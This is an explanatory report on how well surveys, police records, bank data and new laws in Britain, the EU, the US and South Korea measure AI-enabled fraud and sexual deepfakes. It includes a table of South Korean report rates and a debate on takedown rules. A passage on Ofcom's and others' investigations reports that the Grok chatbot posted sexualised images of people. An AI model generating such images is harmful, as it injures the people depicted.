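A 2024 survey estimated losses of $42.7 billion, which is within Gallup's interval, but it reported that 33% of people had been scammed. Spread over a third of US adults, those losses come to less than $500 per victim, about a ninth of Gallup's mean. The 33% is also higher than the 24% who told Gallup they had *ever* lost money to a scam. The two surveys almost certainly counted different things, so their rough agreement on total losses is not reassuring.

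Gallup also asked whether the scam included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. The question covered 472 scams against respondents or members of their households, so 12% is fewer than 60 cases. Respondents had to judge for themselves, and Gallup warns that they may find AI hard to detect. As with the FBI's keyword count, errors can make the figure too high or too low.

### Why the FBI's AI total can't be scaled up

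Gallup's estimate is about 3.3 times the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. For several reasons, it would be wrong to multiply the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses by the same ratio, which would give $2.9 billion.

The two totals in this ratio are not directly comparable, because the FBI's includes company losses and Gallup's covers only individual adults. Victims are also more likely to report large losses. In Gallup's data, victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection agency) or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of scams of $2,000 or more. The average loss in AI-related complaints to the FBI is almost $40,000. If victims report losses that large unusually often, the correct multiplier for AI fraud is smaller than 3.3.

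AI attribution has the opposite effect. Only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, whereas Gallup asked everyone about it and got 12%. Scaling up for unreported scams doesn't correct for reported scams in which the victim never mentioned AI.

The 12% is a share of scams, not of money, so applying it to $68 billion to get about $8 billion isn't an improvement. The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion estimate has a related problem. Its multiplier of about seven is close to Gallup's ratio for the number of scams, of which only 13% reached federal authorities, but about twice Gallup's ratio for money.

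### Blackmail

According to The New Daily (2024), 14.5% of adults told researchers that someone had threatened to share intimate images of them. This figure covers sexual extortion of any kind, including with real photos. Readers could easily mistake it for an AI statistic because Henry, Ray and Stevens present it as "one in seven" in an article about extortion that AI tools are making worse. Zheng explains in *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* that Google paid for the study and gave Henry a second grant specifically for AI-generated images.

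The closest figure for AI is 1.2%, the share of respondents who told Umbach and colleagues that someone had threatened to share a deepfake video of them. Both figures apparently come from the same ten-country survey, so deepfake videos were involved in at most about one in 12 cases of sexual extortion by mid-2023. The 1.2% isn't quite a measure of blackmail, because a former partner can make such a threat out of spite without demanding anything.

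People who are threatened know about it, unlike other victims, so there is less reason to think the survey missed them, though shame may still keep some from answering. But if 1% of respondents wrongly reported a threat, the 1.2% would fall to 0.2%, so we can't tell from the survey whether the crime is rare or very rare.

Of the respondents who admitted sharing sexual deepfakes, 20% said they did it for financial gain, according to Hedrih. Of all respondents, 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist, though the person threatened would have no way of knowing that. There is even less evidence about teenagers. Cubitt and colleagues' screening question about images asked only whether anyone had shared them, so a boy who paid a blackmailer to keep a fake private could truthfully answer no.

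## Laws against deepfakes and fraud, and the records they create

Surveys record only what people know and choose to report. Police and regulators can find out more, because they can search a phone or demand a company's files. But they mostly record what they must establish to apply the law, and few laws depend on whether anyone used AI.

### Punishing makers and sharers

In England and Wales, anyone who creates a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or asks somebody else to create one, now commits a crime even if nobody else sees it. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026. Its definition doesn't mention AI and covers any image that looks like an intimate photograph or film of a person but isn't one, or isn't only one, so it includes pictures edited by hand. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove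 which software the offender used, but conviction figures won't show how many cases involved AI.

The EU's Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women is unusual in requiring member states to produce statistics, including the yearly number of reported offences and convictions. States have until June 2027 to make it a crime to share intimate material of someone without their consent. But the directive covers real and manipulated images in one article, so even a full breakdown by offence wouldn't separate the two. It also doesn't cover making a deepfake without sharing it.

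South Korean police count deepfake sex crimes separately, and their figures show how changes in policing and the law within weeks of each other can affect such a count. In August 2024, news broke that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August. Legislators then made possessing or viewing such material a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety*. The change took effect on 16 October.

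The first four rows below are the differences between successive police totals reported in Asiae's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*, The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes* and Asiae's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The last row uses a total from The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026), and its period overlaps with the fourth row's by about four weeks.

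| Period | Reports | Days | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January – 27 August 2024 | 445 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 28 August – 25 September (crackdown begins) | 367 | 29 | 12.7 |
| 26 September – 14 October | 109 | 19 | 5.7 |
| 15 October – 28 November (new law in force) | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 1,553 | 365 | 4.3 |

(Asiae dates its last total, 649 cases, to January through November, but the daily rate it gives only fits the 93 days from 28 August.)

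The sevenfold rise in South Korean deepfake reports between the summer and September more likely came from victims who had kept quiet, and from people who had just learned from the news that such chat rooms existed, than from a sevenfold rise in the number of deepfakes made. The new law can't have caused the spike, because it took effect seven weeks after the crackdown began. Reports kept falling at first after that, and over the following year they averaged a little over twice the old rate.

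That lasting increase is harder to interpret, because recorded crime depends on three things:

recorded crime = acts × share that the law covers × share that victims report or police discover

Suppose the new law covers 30% more acts than the old one, and the share of those acts that police learn about rises from 10% to 18%. Recorded crime then grows 2.3-fold, about as much as it did in South Korea, even if behaviour does not change. The real values are unknown, so deepfakes may also have become more common. Some of what police found was old. According to ZUM News' *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*, officers in Incheon arrested 15 people over Telegram channels that had distributed about 270 deepfake videos since November 2022.

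Arrests are even more sensitive to police effort. NPR (2024) reported a 48% arrest rate for fake sexual material in 2023. During the later crackdown, police solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported cybersex crimes, or 77%, according to The Korea Herald, although that figure covers every kind of online sex crime. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports the same 3,411 solved cases as a 50% increase on the year before, which a reader could easily mistake for a 50% increase in crime.

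Even a dedicated crime category for deepfakes doesn't guarantee consistent statistics over time. *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025) gives police figures of 52 deepfake cases in 2022 and 548 in 2024. But police had received 921 reports by mid-October 2024, so the 548 cases must have been counted differently.

### Making platforms remove images

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal rule in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

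The Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, or to record whether AI made the image. Many will have a log anyway. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a number so that victims can follow its progress. A regulator could ask for those logs in an investigation, but researchers have no right to them.

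Complaints to the FTC are a poor substitute, because they measure how often platforms fail to handle requests on time. A site that receives 10,000 requests and handles all but ten on time should generate about ten valid complaints, while a site that ignores all of its 100 requests could generate a hundred. The total will also depend on how many people know about the complaint website. The FTC was still explaining how to complain in September 2026, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*.

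So far the enforcement record consists mostly of individual actions, and the ones described here don't include a number of victims. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, because the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

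South Korean police report that they asked for 10,535 harmful videos to be removed or blocked. Like the counts of Grok's images, this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

Britain has also legislated for a 48-hour limit. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, ministers must also designate a registry that gives internet companies information about known intimate images, according to a government factsheet on the Act. Ministers may later require companies to send the registry digital fingerprints of such images. The registry could then count distinct images across platforms, which no hotline or single company can do. To help measure AI fakes, it would have to record whether each image is fake, but the factsheet contains no such requirement.

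### Restricting tools and labelling their output

Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. In October, the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

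The EU amended its AI Act through a regulation of 8 July 2026, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

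Nearly all cases under these laws will involve AI, so attributing them to AI should be easy. However, the totals will be counts of tools and suppliers, so an app with a million users will add as much to the total as one with ten.

The same amending regulation changed the timetable for labelling. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form software can detect. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Another part of Article 50 requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is fake. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so a boy who makes fake nudes of classmates has no duty to label them.

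No one is required to count the marked files, and most of them will be harmless. The marks would help statistics case by case, when a hotline analyst or police officer finds one in a suspicious file and no longer has to guess whether the file is AI-generated. A missing mark would prove very little, since an offender can remove it or use a tool that adds none. A victim who has only heard a cloned voice on the phone usually has no file to check.

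### The Grok investigations

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over the sexualised images that Grok had posted. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers whether the platform assessed and reduced the risk that users would encounter illegal content. On 14 October, after X changed its age checks, Ofcom dropped its assessment of X's duties to protect children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom has not yet made a finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

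The case excludes Grok's developer, xAI, because the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom little power over images that people create with a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). The new Act lets ministers extend the rules to such chatbots. Britain's privacy regulator has opened its own investigation, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. The European Commission has also opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

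These investigations could produce better data than outside researchers' estimates of how many images Grok posted. Ofcom has used its formal powers to collect what it calls an extensive amount of information, and X must have records of prompts and accounts that outsiders could not sample. Ofcom has not published any such figures. X now sends Ofcom quarterly data on how quickly it reviews reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A similar agreement could cover sexual deepfakes.

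### Why fraud records seldom mention AI

Most fraud law punishes deception regardless of the tool used. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant dishonestly made a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. The defendant could have made it with a cloned voice or a forged letter. The court doesn't have to decide which one the fraudster used, so the record of the conviction need not mention it.

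Bank data also don't separate frauds that used deepfakes from those that didn't. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a firm the size of Arup could not use it. The trade body UK Finance publishes losses from this type of fraud, which came to about £450 million in 2024, and sorts cases by the story the fraudster told. It counts an employee who obeys a deepfake of the chief executive under "CEO fraud", along with one who obeys a forged email, and it groups romance fraudsters who use a swapped face with those who only send messages.

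A bank has little reason to investigate whether the voice was real, because the refund doesn't depend on it. The question may matter if the bank suspects gross negligence, since the customer could reply that the fake was very convincing. Banks could ask about AI on the claim form, but customers would often have to guess, as people do when they report fraud to the FBI.

Regulators of online advertising have addressed AI more directly. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission wrote that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions on Facebook and Instagram. It criticised Meta for not sufficiently assessing tactics such as AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The totals include scam advertisements made without AI, and impressions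 measure exposure rather than loss.

### Legislating before the numbers exist

The case for acting early rests on individual victims. The Lancaster boys clearly did serious harm, even without an estimate of how common such cases are, and most crimes were illegal long before anyone surveyed their victims. Delay also harms victims. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* quotes Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of image abuse, who questioned why platforms should get 48 hours to remove images rather than 24 or 12: "Every hour these images remain online compounds the harm."

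This is convincing for laws against making or sharing sexual deepfakes, which burden law-abiding people very little. It is less convincing for duties on platforms and toolmakers, because other people bear the consequences of mistakes. A company that has two days to decide and risks a large fine will probably delete doubtful images. *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content* (Cole, 2026) reports that adult performers lost material they believed was lawful after a British ban on some kinds of pornography. That ban wasn't a deepfake law, but it created a similar incentive to delete.

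Supporters of quick removal can argue that a platform can restore a wrongly deleted clip, but a victim can't undo what strangers have already seen and saved. That may justify accepting some wrongful deletions, but how many depends on how often they happen and how often harmful clips are wrongly left up. Without published totals for requests, refusals and reversals, neither supporters nor critics can show that the balance is right.

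Restrictions on tools raise a different worry about speech. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Better drafting can partly answer this objection, as Britain has tried to do with a defence for people who took all reasonable steps. But "reasonable" is vague, and a small developer may drop a lawful image editor rather than risk a court case over what the word means.

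Other critics doubt that new rules are the priority. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. The slow progress of the Grok cases supports her concern about enforcement. But Ofcom had no power to include xAI in its investigation, so the law had a gap, at least in Britain.

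The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will know whether these laws worked. If recorded deepfake crime in Britain doubles next year, ministers could credit better policing and critics could blame a failed law, and the South Korean figures suggest that either might be wrong. This is a better argument for measuring the harm than for delaying the laws, since a legislature can pass a ban and pay for a survey in the same year, but the survey has to come early. Britain's ban on creating sexual deepfakes is already ten months old, and a first survey now can't show how people would have answered before the ban.
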